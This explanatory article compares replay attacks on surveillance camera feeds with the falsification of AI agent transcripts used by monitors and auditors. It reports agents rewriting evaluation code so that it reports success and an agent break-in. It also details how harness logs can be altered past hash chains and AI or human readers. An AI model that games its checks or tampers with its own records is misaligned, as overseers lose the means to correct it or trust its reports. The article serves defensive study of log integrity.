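# Tampering with surveillance camera feeds and with the logs used to monitor AI systems

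## How camera footage and AI transcripts are recorded, and where they can be falsified

A networked surveillance camera sends video over a computer network to a recorder, the device or server that receives, stores and displays it. Guards watch the live video, called the feed, and investigators review the stored footage when something has gone wrong. An attacker who can make the recorder receive substitute video of a quiet room can deceive both the guards and anyone who later views the stored footage. Researchers have demonstrated this with replayed footage on networked cameras.

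Companies that run AI systems keep a comparable record. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a database, and it works through a task in many steps. The stored record of one run, called a transcript, contains the inputs, the outputs, the tool calls with their results, and the model's reasoning if the company keeps it. A transcript kept so that others can later establish what happened serves as an audit trail.

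People who make and use surveillance cameras were working on the problem of false footage before anyone kept transcripts of AI agents. How much of what they learned applies to AI logs depends on whether the same kinds of tampering work on both records, and on how much digital signatures and tamper-evident storage (which makes later changes detectable) guarantee for each.

### The two recording paths

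A camera's sensor turns light from the scene into numbers, which an encoder inside the camera compresses into video. Cables, switches and routers carry the video to a recorder, and a viewer watches it on a control-room monitor or a phone. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the common arrangement, though the recorder may be a box on the premises or a server in the cloud, and in some small systems the user connects to each camera directly. Some owners only want a visible camera to deter intruders and never look at the footage, but falsification becomes a problem for those who expect the recording to count as evidence.

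A transcript begins when the harness, the software around the model, receives an event such as a user's message or a scheduled task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenClaw-type agents, which are open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. The harness assembles standing instructions from stored memory and descriptions of the available tools, adds the user's request, and sends everything to the model. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to a growing list of messages, and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that it is done or the run reaches a step limit. The harness then replies to the user and usually also writes the messages to a log store, where an automated monitor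 or a human auditor can read them.

Unlike a camera, which records a scene that a second camera or a passer-by could also have seen, a harness takes part in the events it records, because it supplies the model's inputs and carries out the model's actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the best three kept only a log that the harness itself appended to. A language model did the reading for the audit and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last one partial credit.

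Even without tampering, a harness's log may be incomplete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions in a test come partly from the benchmark, partly from the software around the model and partly from the company that serves the model. This can make it difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

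### Four places where either record can go wrong

Someone can falsify camera footage or an AI transcript at the source, on the way to storage, in storage, or when it is displayed. Ordinary faults occur at the same places.

| Place | Camera footage | AI transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone puts a photograph of an empty room in front of the lens | A tool returns "all tests passed" when one test failed, and the harness records the answer accurately |
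| On the way | An old clip replaces the live video before it reaches the recorder | The harness drops one of the model's replies before writing the log |
| Storage | Someone deletes ten minutes from the recorder's disk | A program with access to the log file rewrites a line |
| Display | The guard's screen freezes while the recorder goes on storing the true picture | The log viewer hides tool calls, so the reader sees only the final answer |

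Kalbo and colleagues class frozen frames, looped clips and inserted material as attacks on integrity, whether the attacker alters the video in transit or in storage. They class deleted footage and disabled feeds as attacks on availability. The distinction is less useful to an auditor, because missing footage can mislead just as false footage can.

The dropped reply in the table is a real case that happened without an attack. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from this or one other cause in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with the model GPT-5.5. The records looked orderly and contained nothing false, so the gaps could be found only because the researchers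 had kept a second log outside the harness.

Most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined write their logs to a simple text file, which a malicious extension can overwrite. The researchers tried to tamper with the stored logs of four agents and succeeded on three, including one whose developers had made security a main design goal. They used recommended default settings wherever possible, so a careful administrator might protect the logs better, but most users will not take that care. How much of a run the user sees also varies by design, depending on the messaging channel and a setting for the level of detail. There are good reasons to hide some intermediate messages, which can contain private data, but a user and an auditor can then come away with different accounts of the same run.

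An AI agent can also falsify its results at the source. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents changed the code used to evaluate them so that it reported success whatever they had done. Evaluators discovered the false scores by reading the logs, which is a large part of why people want the logs to be reliable.

### Five questions about a record

Whether a record is "genuine" depends on several questions that can have different answers. Authenticity is whether the record comes from the source it names. Integrity is whether it has stayed the same since it was made or signed. Freshness is whether it shows the time it claims to show, rather than being a replay of an old record. Completeness is whether it contains everything it should. Faithfulness is whether it matches what happened, which even an unaltered record may not do.

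Suppose a guard is watching an empty corridor on a screen, but the footage is from yesterday. It is authentic, because the camera on the wall did film it, and its integrity is intact, because nobody has altered it. A check limited to source and alteration would therefore pass it, even though it isn't fresh. If the recorder files the clip as today's footage, the archive is also incomplete, because footage of the real hour is missing, and unfaithful, because the clip accurately shows yesterday but not today.

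When someone puts a photograph in front of the lens, the footage comes from the right camera, is unaltered and current, and has no gaps, but it shows the photograph instead of the room.

Much of an AI transcript consists of statements about something else, and a transcript can record these faithfully even when they are false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation, but a faithful transcript would include the sentence either way.

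### Hashes, signatures, certificates and revocation

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. Suppose a log entry records that a door opened at 02:14. A toy hash could multiply each digit by its position and add the results, which gives 0×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 4×4 = 23. If someone changes the time to 03:14, the sum becomes 25, which no longer matches the stored 23. This toy hash is weak because a forger could change the time to 00:52, which also gives 23. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that finding a second input with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice.

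Computing a hash requires no secret key, so a forger with access to both the log and its stored hash can alter the log and recompute the hash to match. The hash helps only if someone keeps it where the forger can't change it, or if the camera signs it.

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, a secret one held by the signer and a public one available to anyone. In a miniature version of RSA, a long-established signature method, suppose the camera's secret number is 27 and its public key is the pair 3 and 55. To sign the fingerprint 23, the camera raises 23 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 12. Anyone can check this signature by raising 12 to the power 3, which gives 1,728, and dividing by 55. The remainder is 23, which matches the fingerprint. The altered entry has the fingerprint 25, so the check fails. With numbers this small, a forger could find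 the secret by trial and error, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

A valid signature shows the reader that the holder of a particular secret key signed the entry. To know that the holder is the camera over the north door, the reader also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to that camera. The signer is normally a certificate authority, an organisation the reader already trusts. Some devices instead use self-signed certificates, in which the device's own key signs the statement. An impostor can make one just as easily, so these certificates prove little unless the reader has confirmed the key some other way. Kalbo and colleagues report that surveillance servers often accept them because manufacturers want their servers to work with many models of camera. They found at least 260,415 devices from the manufacturer Hikvision exposed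 to the internet, of which only 53 offered an encrypted login, all using self-signed certificates. The count is from 2019 and doesn't describe today's products.

If a thief copies the secret key, everything the thief signs with it will pass the check, because the key produces valid signatures whoever uses it. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate by announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer, but this protects only readers who look for the announcement. The camera's signatures from before the theft are genuine, but the thief can backdate forgeries, so anyone who wants to keep trusting the old footage needs independent evidence of when each signature was made.

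Signatures therefore support integrity and, with a sound certificate, authenticity. A signed time helps establish freshness if the clock was right and someone compares it with the current time. Signing each clip separately does not protect completeness, because if someone removes a clip along with its signature, the remaining clips still pass verification. Hash chains, which link entries together, and checkpoints, which lodge signed summaries with outsiders, can reveal some of these removals.

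A record can pass a hash-chain check without being faithful to what happened. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

### Who reads AI transcripts, and what they take for granted

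No human reads most transcripts. Automated monitors, usually other AI models, check them and flag suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Such monitoring depends on the reasoning reaching the monitor intact. It also depends on the reasoning reflecting why the model acted as it did, which protecting the log cannot ensure.

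Test runs may be graded by programs, models or people. Some graders inspect the outcome itself, such as the airline's database. Others work from the transcript and assume the tool results in it are true. Testing organisations also use transcripts to check the scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using them to catch problems that would undermine the institute's claims about what a model can do. Nobody can read every transcript in a large dataset, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling, with particular attention to runs that ended in errors or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. This works well for finding faults that leave a trace, but a run would not stand out if the odd-looking part were missing from its record.

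Incident investigators work after the event, from the records they are given. When the evaluation organisation METR examined a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that its datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents because of the volume. Such investigators have to trust both the logs and the company's collection of the data.

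The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. An annotated edition of *Article 12* gives December 2027 as the earliest date this requirement applies. Authorities may demand access to the logs by a reasoned request, but only to the extent that the provider controls them, under a provision reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 21 Cooperation with Competent Authorities* page. A regulator who relies on these logs assumes that the provider's record fairly reflects what the system did.

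Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and mixed them with the originals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones, which would make it tiresome to use. Three people also read each record and decided by majority vote, catching 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagging 10% of the untouched ones. Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell which copy was altered even when it saw both, so cruder tampering may be easier to spot.

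## Replayed footage on networked surveillance cameras

Between 2009 and 2019, several groups of security researchers replaced a networked camera's video with a still picture or an old clip. They did this on test equipment, in laboratories and on conference stages. The point where they inserted the false picture varied between demonstrations, and it affects what a recorder would have kept and which defences would have helped.

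These demonstrations had a precedent in 2007, when Amir Azam and Adrian Pastor of the London security firm ProCheckUp found that they could change which video file an Axis 2100 camera played back. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported the finding in *Hacking Security Cameras*.

### Four demonstrations

At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in 2009, Jason Ostrom and Arjun Sambamoorthy tampered with a Cisco video surveillance system in front of about 800 people. They worked for Viper Lab, the research arm of Sipera Systems, which sold security products for internet telephony and video. The camera pointed at part of an office desk and a chair. They first replaced the picture with a clip from the film *The Italian Job*, an obvious substitution. Then, when an arm reached in for a water bottle, they switched to a still picture taken earlier, and the screen kept showing the bottle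 after it was gone. Dan Dunkel, a consultant in the audience, described the demonstration in Security Magazine's *How Secure is IP Video?* (2009).

In Dark Reading's *Researchers Hack IP Video*, Ostrom said an attacker would need physical access to the network carrying the video. He blamed the way organisations set up their systems, not the products. Sipera had assessed more than 100 Fortune 500 companies and found that only 5% had proper protections, such as having encryption turned on in their video systems. The figure is only a rough guide, because Sipera sold such protections and companies that have their security assessed are not a random sample.

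In his talk *Exploiting Network Surveillance Cameras Like a Hollywood Hacker*, at the Black Hat security conference in 2013, Craig Heffner, a vulnerability researcher at Tactical Network Solutions in Maryland, presented flaws that let a remote attacker take full control of cameras from D-Link, Trendnet, Cisco and three other manufacturers. In the attack, the viewer saw a harmless image, such as an empty shop or lift, instead of the live feed, according to *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on detecting such attacks. Before the talk, NDTV reported that Heffner had found hundreds of thousands of surveillance cameras that anyone could reach over the internet.

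Two years later, at DEF CON in August 2015, Eric Van Albert and Zach Banks presented *Looping Surveillance Cameras through Live Editing of Network Streams*. Their device, which cost about $500 to build, sat on the cable between a camera and the guards' screens. One of the presenters picked the lock of a miniature safe on stage and took the coins while the screen showed a loop of the safe untouched. According to Gizmodo's *I Watched Hackers Pull Off a Real Life Ocean's 11 Heist*, the loop included the running clock from the live picture, so a guard checking the screen would have seen the correct time. Thieves would need to reach the cable first, but could then control the device from far away, according to *Heists go Hollywood with DefCon hacks* (2015), a report by the news agency AFP.

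The software also worked for someone other than its inventors. *Live Editing of Network Streams* (Gilmore, 2016) reports a student project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, that used the same software on three cameras. Gilmore could also keep the original time stamp on the looped picture.

The 2019 demonstration came from Forescout, a company that sells network-monitoring software. Its researchers set up a laboratory in the Netherlands to resemble a modern office building, with cameras, smart lights and a recorder. They assumed that the attacker had already got into the building's network. Forescout's *Rise of the Machines* shows the recorder displaying old footage while the camera was filming something else. In one variant of the attack, the true and false video interfered with each other, and the recorder variously showed a frozen picture, the old footage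 or a green screen.

Of the four demonstrations, only Forescout's provides good evidence of what the recorder saved. The real video no longer reached the recorder during the replay, so anything it saved must have been the old footage. Accounts of the other three describe only what appeared on a screen, not what a recorder stored. In the 2009 and 2015 demonstrations, the attackers substituted the video on the network, so a recorder further along the same path would also have received the false video. Some cameras also keep a copy of their own footage, and that copy might have survived. It would be less trustworthy after an attack like Heffner's, because the attacker controlled the camera.

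### Why the recorder reported nothing wrong

A recorder of this kind checks that video is arriving. When Forescout's researchers blocked the video, the picture disappeared and the recorder kept trying to reconnect, which an attentive guard would notice. When they supplied old video in the expected format, the recorder reported normal operation because it did not check which device had produced the video or when.

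The camera's password did not solve this problem. The recorder usually logs in to the camera, which establishes that the recorder is allowed to watch, but not that the video coming back is from the same camera. *Hacking Video Surveillance Networks*, a post by the security research group GNUCITIZEN, criticized the surveillance systems of the time for having no way to check whether the device at the other end was the expected camera.

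The streaming protocols that cameras use have secure versions, which encrypt the video, verify its source and reject replayed video. Forescout's researchers wrote that these versions were rarely in use in the large companies' surveillance networks they had seen. "It's about adoption," Elisa Costante, who directed the research, told CyberScoop in *Camera obscura*. She wanted customers to demand secure settings as the default. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Replace IP Camera Feed With Fake Footage*, some devices did not support the secure versions at all, and the people who installed cameras often knew little about computer security. The article also reports a 2019 search that found 4,657,284 devices on the public internet offering unencrypted video streaming, with the largest numbers in China, the United States and Brazil.

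The secure protocols would have defeated the attacks of 2009, 2015 and 2019, which all replaced video between the camera and the screen or recorder. They would not have stopped Heffner, who controlled the camera itself, because an encrypted connection protects whatever video the camera sends, including video an attacker has substituted inside the camera. Encryption in transit also doesn't protect footage stored on the recorder's disk, which is one reason manufacturers have started signing video inside the camera.

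A building's owner can also watch the network for signs of a substitution. Forescout's monitoring product raised an alert when an unfamiliar device began sending video to the recorder, which had not checked the video's source. Forescout gives no error rates for the product and acknowledges that some warning signs, such as a camera restarting, also occur during ordinary maintenance.

### How many cameras are still exposed

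In *Security of CCTV and Video Surveillance Systems*, Costin (2016) reviewed published vulnerabilities, conference talks and news reports, and found weaknesses in nearly every part of a surveillance system. One earlier study in the review examined four cloud-based systems and found vulnerabilities in all of them, including some that let an outsider insert forged video. Costin also warned that malicious software inside a camera could blur particular faces or number plates, or stop recording when a chosen image came into view. The software might already be there when the customer buys the camera, and such a function would be far harder to find if it were built into the hardware.

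Costin describes how image-processing errors, with no attacker involved, caused some Xerox scanners and photocopiers to change numbers in the documents they copied. Modern cameras also process images heavily before anyone sees them, and Costin thought it reasonable to expect similar errors there.

The 2019 survey by Kalbo and colleagues found over a million cameras and more than 125,000 surveillance servers exposed to the internet, about 90% of them without an encrypted login page. It lists insiders, from security officers to system administrators, among the likely attackers. An insider who wanted to replay footage would already have the network access that the researchers in 2009 and 2019 had to assume.

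Cameras have since gained built-in AI that is meant to tell a burglar from a dog and alert the owner, and attackers can target this AI too. At DEF CON in 2024, Kasimir Schulz and Ryan Tracey of the security company HiddenLayer presented an attack on the AI in a Wyze home camera (SC Media, 2024). The attack affected the camera's labels but not its video, so an owner who waits for alerts could miss a break-in that the camera filmed correctly.

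Recent counts suggest that large manufacturers have improved their cameras' security but makers of cheap devices have not. Zukas (2026), in *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required*, used a public index of internet-connected devices to count exposed cameras in May 2026. More than three million were reachable, and 21,786 showed live video without a login. Only 0.06% of Hikvision cameras and almost no Dahua cameras were open, because both companies now make buyers set a password before first use, but 27% of one class of budget recorders were. Zukas works for Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, but he explains his method and calls the total a minimum because he tried no passwords. The security company Bitsight reported more than 40,000 openly accessible cameras in June 2025, but it counted differently, so the lower figure for 2026 does not show that the problem is shrinking.

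A login page is also weak evidence that a camera is secure. Attackers took over more than 14,500 Dahua cameras in 35 days in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign*. Zukas's count would have missed nearly all of these cameras.

These figures count cameras that strangers can watch or take over through the internet, but they don't measure how many cameras are vulnerable to replay. The network attacks of 2009, 2015 and 2019 took place on local connections inside a building, which an internet-wide search cannot detect. A company may have no cameras exposed to the internet and still send unencrypted video to its recorder.

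### What criminals have done to cameras

A brief search found no confirmed crime in which someone used replayed footage to hide. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful replay leaves ordinary-looking footage and the victim may never suspect the camera.

The crimes that do appear in public reports are simpler, such as spying through cameras or disabling them. An employee of the American security company ADT admitted to viewing the cameras in dozens of customers' homes, mostly to spy on women and couples (Schneier, 2021, *Insider Attack on Home Surveillance Systems*). In a shop burglary reported by Cook Islands News, the intruders allegedly cut the camera wires and smashed the office computers. Footage of the break-in survived, but the people in it had covered their faces.

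Many attackers hijack cameras for purposes unrelated to the footage. In October 2016 the Mirai malware used hijacked cameras and other devices to cut off access to Twitter, PayPal and other websites. In January 2017 criminals took over police cameras in Washington, D.C. to distribute ransomware, and a Romanian woman later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. CyberScoop's article on Forescout's replay cites both cases as real attacks on cameras, but neither involved false footage. Such attacks have continued, and in 2026 the SANS Internet Storm Center traced an attack on another system to a compromised video recorder in Spain.

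Nobody seems to have counted camera crimes by type, but thieves have good reason to prefer the cruder methods. To replay footage, they need access to the network or the camera, a suitable clip and some confidence that the switch will go unnoticed. Wearing a mask or cutting a wire requires much less preparation. Thieves who can reach the recorder may also find it easier to delete the footage. But cutting and deleting leave a visible gap, so replay would appeal most to someone who needs the owner to keep trusting the record.

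### Checking the picture against a second sensor

One way to look for false footage is to search the video for signs of editing. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) reviews methods for finding duplicated, inserted or reordered frames. Such edits are hard to find in surveillance video because, as Lakshmanan and colleagues point out, a camera in an empty corridor produces nearly identical pictures all night even without tampering. A detector that looks for repetition would raise constant false alarms.

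The SurFi system compares the video with Wi-Fi signals in the same room. A human body reflects radio waves, so a person who moves between a Wi-Fi transmitter and a receiver changes the received signal. When the Wi-Fi data indicates movement, SurFi records when it started, when it stopped and how often it repeated. It then checks the video for the same three things and adds one point for each match.

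Suppose the Wi-Fi data indicates movement from second 8 to second 28, repeating 0.6 times a second. The live video shows someone raising and lowering an arm at that rate from second 9 to second 27. SurFi allows differences of 2.5 seconds at the start, 2 seconds at the end and 0.25 repetitions a second, so all three measurements match and the video scores 3. A looped clip might instead show someone clapping 1.6 times a second from second 9 to second 33. Only the start matches, so the clip scores 1.

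Lakshmanan and colleagues tested this in one office, 4.9 by 2.6 metres, with two laptops for the Wi-Fi and a phone as the camera. Four people each performed three movements (moving an arm up and down, thumping a table and clapping) 21 times, which gave 84 genuine recordings of each movement. To imitate an attack, the researchers paired the Wi-Fi data from each recording with every video of the other two movements, making 14,112 false pairs per movement. Genuine pairs scored between 2.5 and 2.8 on average, and false pairs about 0.8.

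Scores for individual events varied too much for one event to give a reliable result. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 0.1% of genuine cases, SurFi detected 36% of the false videos from a single event and 98.8% when it averaged the scores from five. The researchers built the sequences of five by joining separate recordings at random. A thief who finished in one quick movement would probably have escaped detection at that setting.

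The experiment also differed from a real burglary. The three movements had clearly different rhythms, which made them easier to tell apart. Every false video showed a person moving, whereas a burglar would more likely loop footage of an empty room. Such a loop should be easier to detect because it would show no movement, but the reported tests did not include one. People walking in the corridor outside could trigger the detector when the receiver was 0.9 metres from the corridor, but not when it was 3.6 metres or more away.

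*Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Secure-Pose. One neural network estimates the positions of people's limbs from Wi-Fi signals alone. A second compares these estimates with the poses visible in the video to detect whether the video has been forged. Unlike SurFi, Secure-Pose can also indicate where in the picture someone has been erased or added.

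The researchers collected about half an hour of data in each of three places, two offices and a corridor, while zero to four people behaved as they liked. Each place yielded more than 11,000 matched video frames and Wi-Fi samples. The researchers falsified half the clips, either by swapping in another clip or erasing people from the picture.

| | SurFi (2019) | Secure-Pose (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Places tested | One small office | Two offices and a corridor |
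| People in view | One | None to four |
| Replayed video detected | 36% from one event, 98.8% from five | 99.3% of clips |
| Genuine video wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1.0% of clips |
| Training needed | None, but thresholds need adjusting to the room | Yes, and tested only in the rooms used for training |

Secure-Pose did slightly worse when the forger erased people instead of replaying a whole clip, detecting 99.1% of the forged clips and wrongly flagging 2.6% of the genuine ones. Because the researchers trained and tested it in the same rooms, the results do not show how well it would work in a new building or with the furniture rearranged.

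The false-alarm rate would be a more immediate problem for a guard. Each clip lasted about 1.6 seconds, so a day of footage from one camera contains about 54,000 clips. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that camera would produce around 540 false alarms a day if the system judged each clip separately. An operator could wait for several suspicious clips in a row before responding, which would help unless the errors tended to occur in succession.

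Both systems compare the video with a second, independent observation of the same events, which can expose a false feed even when nothing in the video looks wrong. To avoid detection, an attacker has to falsify both records so that they agree. Both papers assume that attackers cannot do this. Lakshmanan and colleagues knew of no demonstrated attack on the Wi-Fi measurements, and Huang and colleagues considered convincing imitations extremely difficult. This assumption may hold for the radio signals in the room, but the measurements also have to travel to the computer that compares them with the video. If the measurements and the video share a network, an intruder who controls it may be able to replace both.

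*A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019), by researchers at Binghamton University, proposes using the electricity supply for the second observation instead of another sensor in the room. The power grid's frequency drifts slightly from moment to moment, which can leave traces in a recording. Comparing these traces with a reference record of the grid's frequency can reveal that a supposedly live video is old.

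Room lighting can serve a similar purpose. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes lamps that embed a code of up to 128 bits in a ten-second video by switching between two kinds of light too subtly for people to notice. A missing code suggests that someone filmed the scene elsewhere. The code would have to change over time to catch a replay from the same room, because old footage would otherwise contain the same code. The lamps and the checking system would then have to share a secret schedule, which an attacker might steal.

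A camera feed can also be checked by visiting the site. In September 2025, officials remotely monitoring a Chinese coal mine noticed odd methane readings and a camera at the wrong angle, and sent people to look. The Shaanxi Department of Emergency Management reported that the camera had long pointed away from a key area and that nearly six hours of gas data were missing from one day in August. It blamed negligent management, not sabotage.

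Dai and colleagues applied the same principle when they used a second log, kept outside the harness, to find the replies missing from SWE-agent's records. Their log also contained the missing text, whereas a Wi-Fi receiver may only detect that somebody was moving around the vault while the screen showed it empty. It would not identify the person or what they took.

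## The ONVIF standard for video signed inside the camera

If a camera signs its video before sending it, the signatures stay with the footage on the recorder's disk and in any copy the police or an insurer later receives. Manufacturers protect footage in different ways, which is awkward for investigators who collect it from many makes of camera. ONVIF, an industry forum founded in 2008 to make security products from different companies work together, is finishing a common method.

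### Where the standard stands

ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) describes how a camera signs video and how a player can check the signatures. ONVIF published the first version in December 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version, 26.06, dates from June 2026.

A second document, the Media Signing Add-on, sets out what a product must do before its maker can advertise it as conforming. On 26 August 2026 ONVIF (2026) announced a release candidate, which members can use to build and test products, and said it expected to publish the final version at the end of the year. A search in early December found no final version. Until there is one, no maker can claim that a camera or recorder conforms, according to the questions and answers in ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*.

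The specification still describes a field for manufacturers' own data, although its list of revisions records that the June version removed it.

The Swedish camera maker Axis released the code for a very similar method at the end of 2021, hoping that other manufacturers would adopt it. Axis' *Signed video* explains the method to software developers and gives figures for how much data it adds. In *Maintaining trust in video surveillance through signed video*, Axis engineer Stefan Lundberg says that any manufacturer using the design must sign the video inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that each signature belongs to one device.

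### How the camera signs a group of frames

ONVIF bases its signing method on the groups of frames that cameras use to compress video. Each group starts with a complete picture, called the I-frame. The frames after it mostly record what has changed, so a player cannot display them properly without the I-frame.

The camera first hashes the I-frame. If H is the hash function and I is the I-frame, this gives an anchor hash, h_anch = H(I). The camera then hashes each later frame F, joins the anchor and the result end to end, and hashes the pair:

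hash(F) = H(h_anch, H(F))

Each frame's fingerprint therefore depends on the I-frame as well as on the frame itself. If someone changes the I-frame, every fingerprint in the group changes. (Some cameras split a frame into several pieces and hash each piece, but the principle is the same.)

The camera collects the fingerprints in a list and hashes the list to get a single fingerprint for the group. ONVIF calls this the gophash, from "group of pictures":

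gophash = H(h_anch, hash(F1), hash(F2), …, hash(FN))

The list and the gophash go into what ONVIF calls a document. The document also contains the time of the group's first frame, the time of the next group's first frame, a counter that goes up by one for each document, and the hash of the previous group's I-frame. This hash fixes the order of the groups, much as a hash chain does for the entries in a text log. Axis uses the hash of the next group's I-frame instead. ONVIF added the time of the next group's first frame in December 2025, so a player can now calculate how long each group lasted.

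The camera then hashes the document, and its secure hardware signs the result with the secret key:

signature = sign(H(document))

The document and signature travel inside the video, in a kind of data frame that ordinary players ignore. Signing takes a moment and the camera does not delay the video for it, so the signature for one group of frames usually arrives among the frames of the next. If groups are too short for the camera to sign each one in time, it may sign only every few groups. For groups longer than five seconds, ONVIF recommends signing partway through.

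The video also carries the camera's public key and the certificates that connect that key to the manufacturer. It leaves out the root certificate at the top of the chain, because a viewer should get that from a trusted source outside the file. An owner can load their own signing key into the camera, and the manufacturer's key then signs the frame that introduces the new key.

If a camera records 25 frames a second in groups of 50 and uses 32-byte hashes, the list takes up 50 × 32 = 1,600 bytes every two seconds. That is 6.4 kilobits a second, or about 69 megabytes a day.

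The signature, certificates and device details add to that. Axis reports that its own method adds 12 to 35 kilobits a second, depending on the frame rate and the length of the groups. In its figures, each extra frame per second adds about 0.26 kilobits a second, which matches a 32-byte hash per frame. The rest is roughly 2.4 kilobytes per group, so the example camera would need about 16 kilobits a second in all. Axis considers the increase negligible on a local network, but a customer who pays to send video to a cloud service should account for it.

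To save data, an ONVIF camera can leave out the list and send only the gophash. A player can then tell that something in the group is wrong or missing, but not which frame is affected.

### What a player reports

A player checks the certificates and the signature, then hashes the received frames the same way the camera did. If its gophash matches the signed one, all 50 frames pass in a single comparison. Otherwise, the player goes through the list frame by frame. ONVIF's guidance for players defines four verdicts, which would apply to the example camera as follows.

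| Change to the recording | What the player finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the 20th frame of a group | The 20th fingerprint does not match | Not authentic |
| Someone deletes the 20th frame | 49 fingerprints match and one frame is missing | Authentic with missing parts |
| Someone removes group 4,022 and its signature | The counter jumps from 4,021 to 4,023, and the link in group 4,023 does not match the group before it | Unclear from the text |
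| Someone strips out every signature | There is nothing to check | Not signed |
| Nobody changes anything | Every fingerprint matches | Authentic |

Each verdict covers one group, so if someone alters a single frame in an hour of video, the other 1,799 groups still pass.

The specification's verdict on a deleted frame is milder than the one ONVIF has described publicly. In *Secure at the source*, an interview with the trade site asmag.com, ONVIF's chairman Leo Levit said that verification fails if frames have been removed, and that the player then signals that the video is not valid. The milder verdict is practical because networks lose data, and the player might otherwise keep marking footage from a camera on a poor connection as "not authentic". But the player cannot tell a lost frame from a deleted one, so a viewer who sees this verdict should find out which moments are missing.

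The specification supports two different verdicts when a whole group is missing. Under one passage, the player marks a video as not authentic if some of its signature frames are missing, but the guidance for players uses "authentic with missing parts" whenever anything is missing. The gap is detectable either way, and the signed times would also show it, because group 4,021 ends two seconds before group 4,023 begins.

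These checks detect gaps in the middle of a recording, but not footage left out at the beginning or end, because ONVIF wants people to be able to verify an exported part of a recording. If a break-in lasted from 02:14 to 02:20 and the owner exports the footage from 02:20 onwards, the player will correctly report that the video is authentic, even though it omits the break-in. The first group of a new signed stream also has zeros where the link would be, so if a camera restarts, a viewer would have to compare the signed times to see how long it was off.

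The last seconds of a clip can be unsigned even when nobody has tampered with the video, because the stream may stop before the final signature arrives. Axis advises developers to be prepared to show those frames as unverified.

### Replayed footage with valid signatures

Suppose an intruder saves ten minutes of signed video from the example camera, starting at 02:14 on Tuesday, and sends it to the recorder at 02:14 on Friday. The camera filmed and signed every frame, so the certificates, fingerprints and signatures are all valid.

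A clip from Tuesday that is replayed on Friday still carries Tuesday's signed times and counter values. Suppose the clip starts with group 4,021. By the same time on Friday, the camera will have signed another 129,600 groups, so the recorder should be receiving group 133,621. Instead, the counter drops from 133,620 to 4,021. If the clip runs in a loop, the counter climbs to 4,320 and drops back to 4,021 every ten minutes. A player that follows the links through the whole night's recording should detect that the groups are out of order.

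An investigator is more likely to export just the minutes around the theft. A clip labelled 02:15 to 02:20 on Friday would contain groups 4,051 to 4,200 in unbroken order, and only the signed date would not match the label.

ONVIF's guidance does not include comparing the signed time with a trusted clock or with the time under which the recorder filed the footage, so a player that followed it exactly would report this clip as authentic. The guidance mentions dates only in connection with certificates. Because these may have expired by the time someone checks an old recording, it recommends validating them against the "claimed recording date" instead of the current date. This makes sense for a trial held years after the event, but it does not establish that the claimed date is correct. The guidance is also marked as informative, which in a standard means it is advice, not a requirement.

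ONVIF gives a changed timestamp as an example of the manipulation that signing is meant to expose. Changing the signed time would make the signature fail, but an attacker can replay old video without changing that time. If the recorder files Tuesday's video under Friday, the signature still verifies because it doesn't cover the recorder's label.

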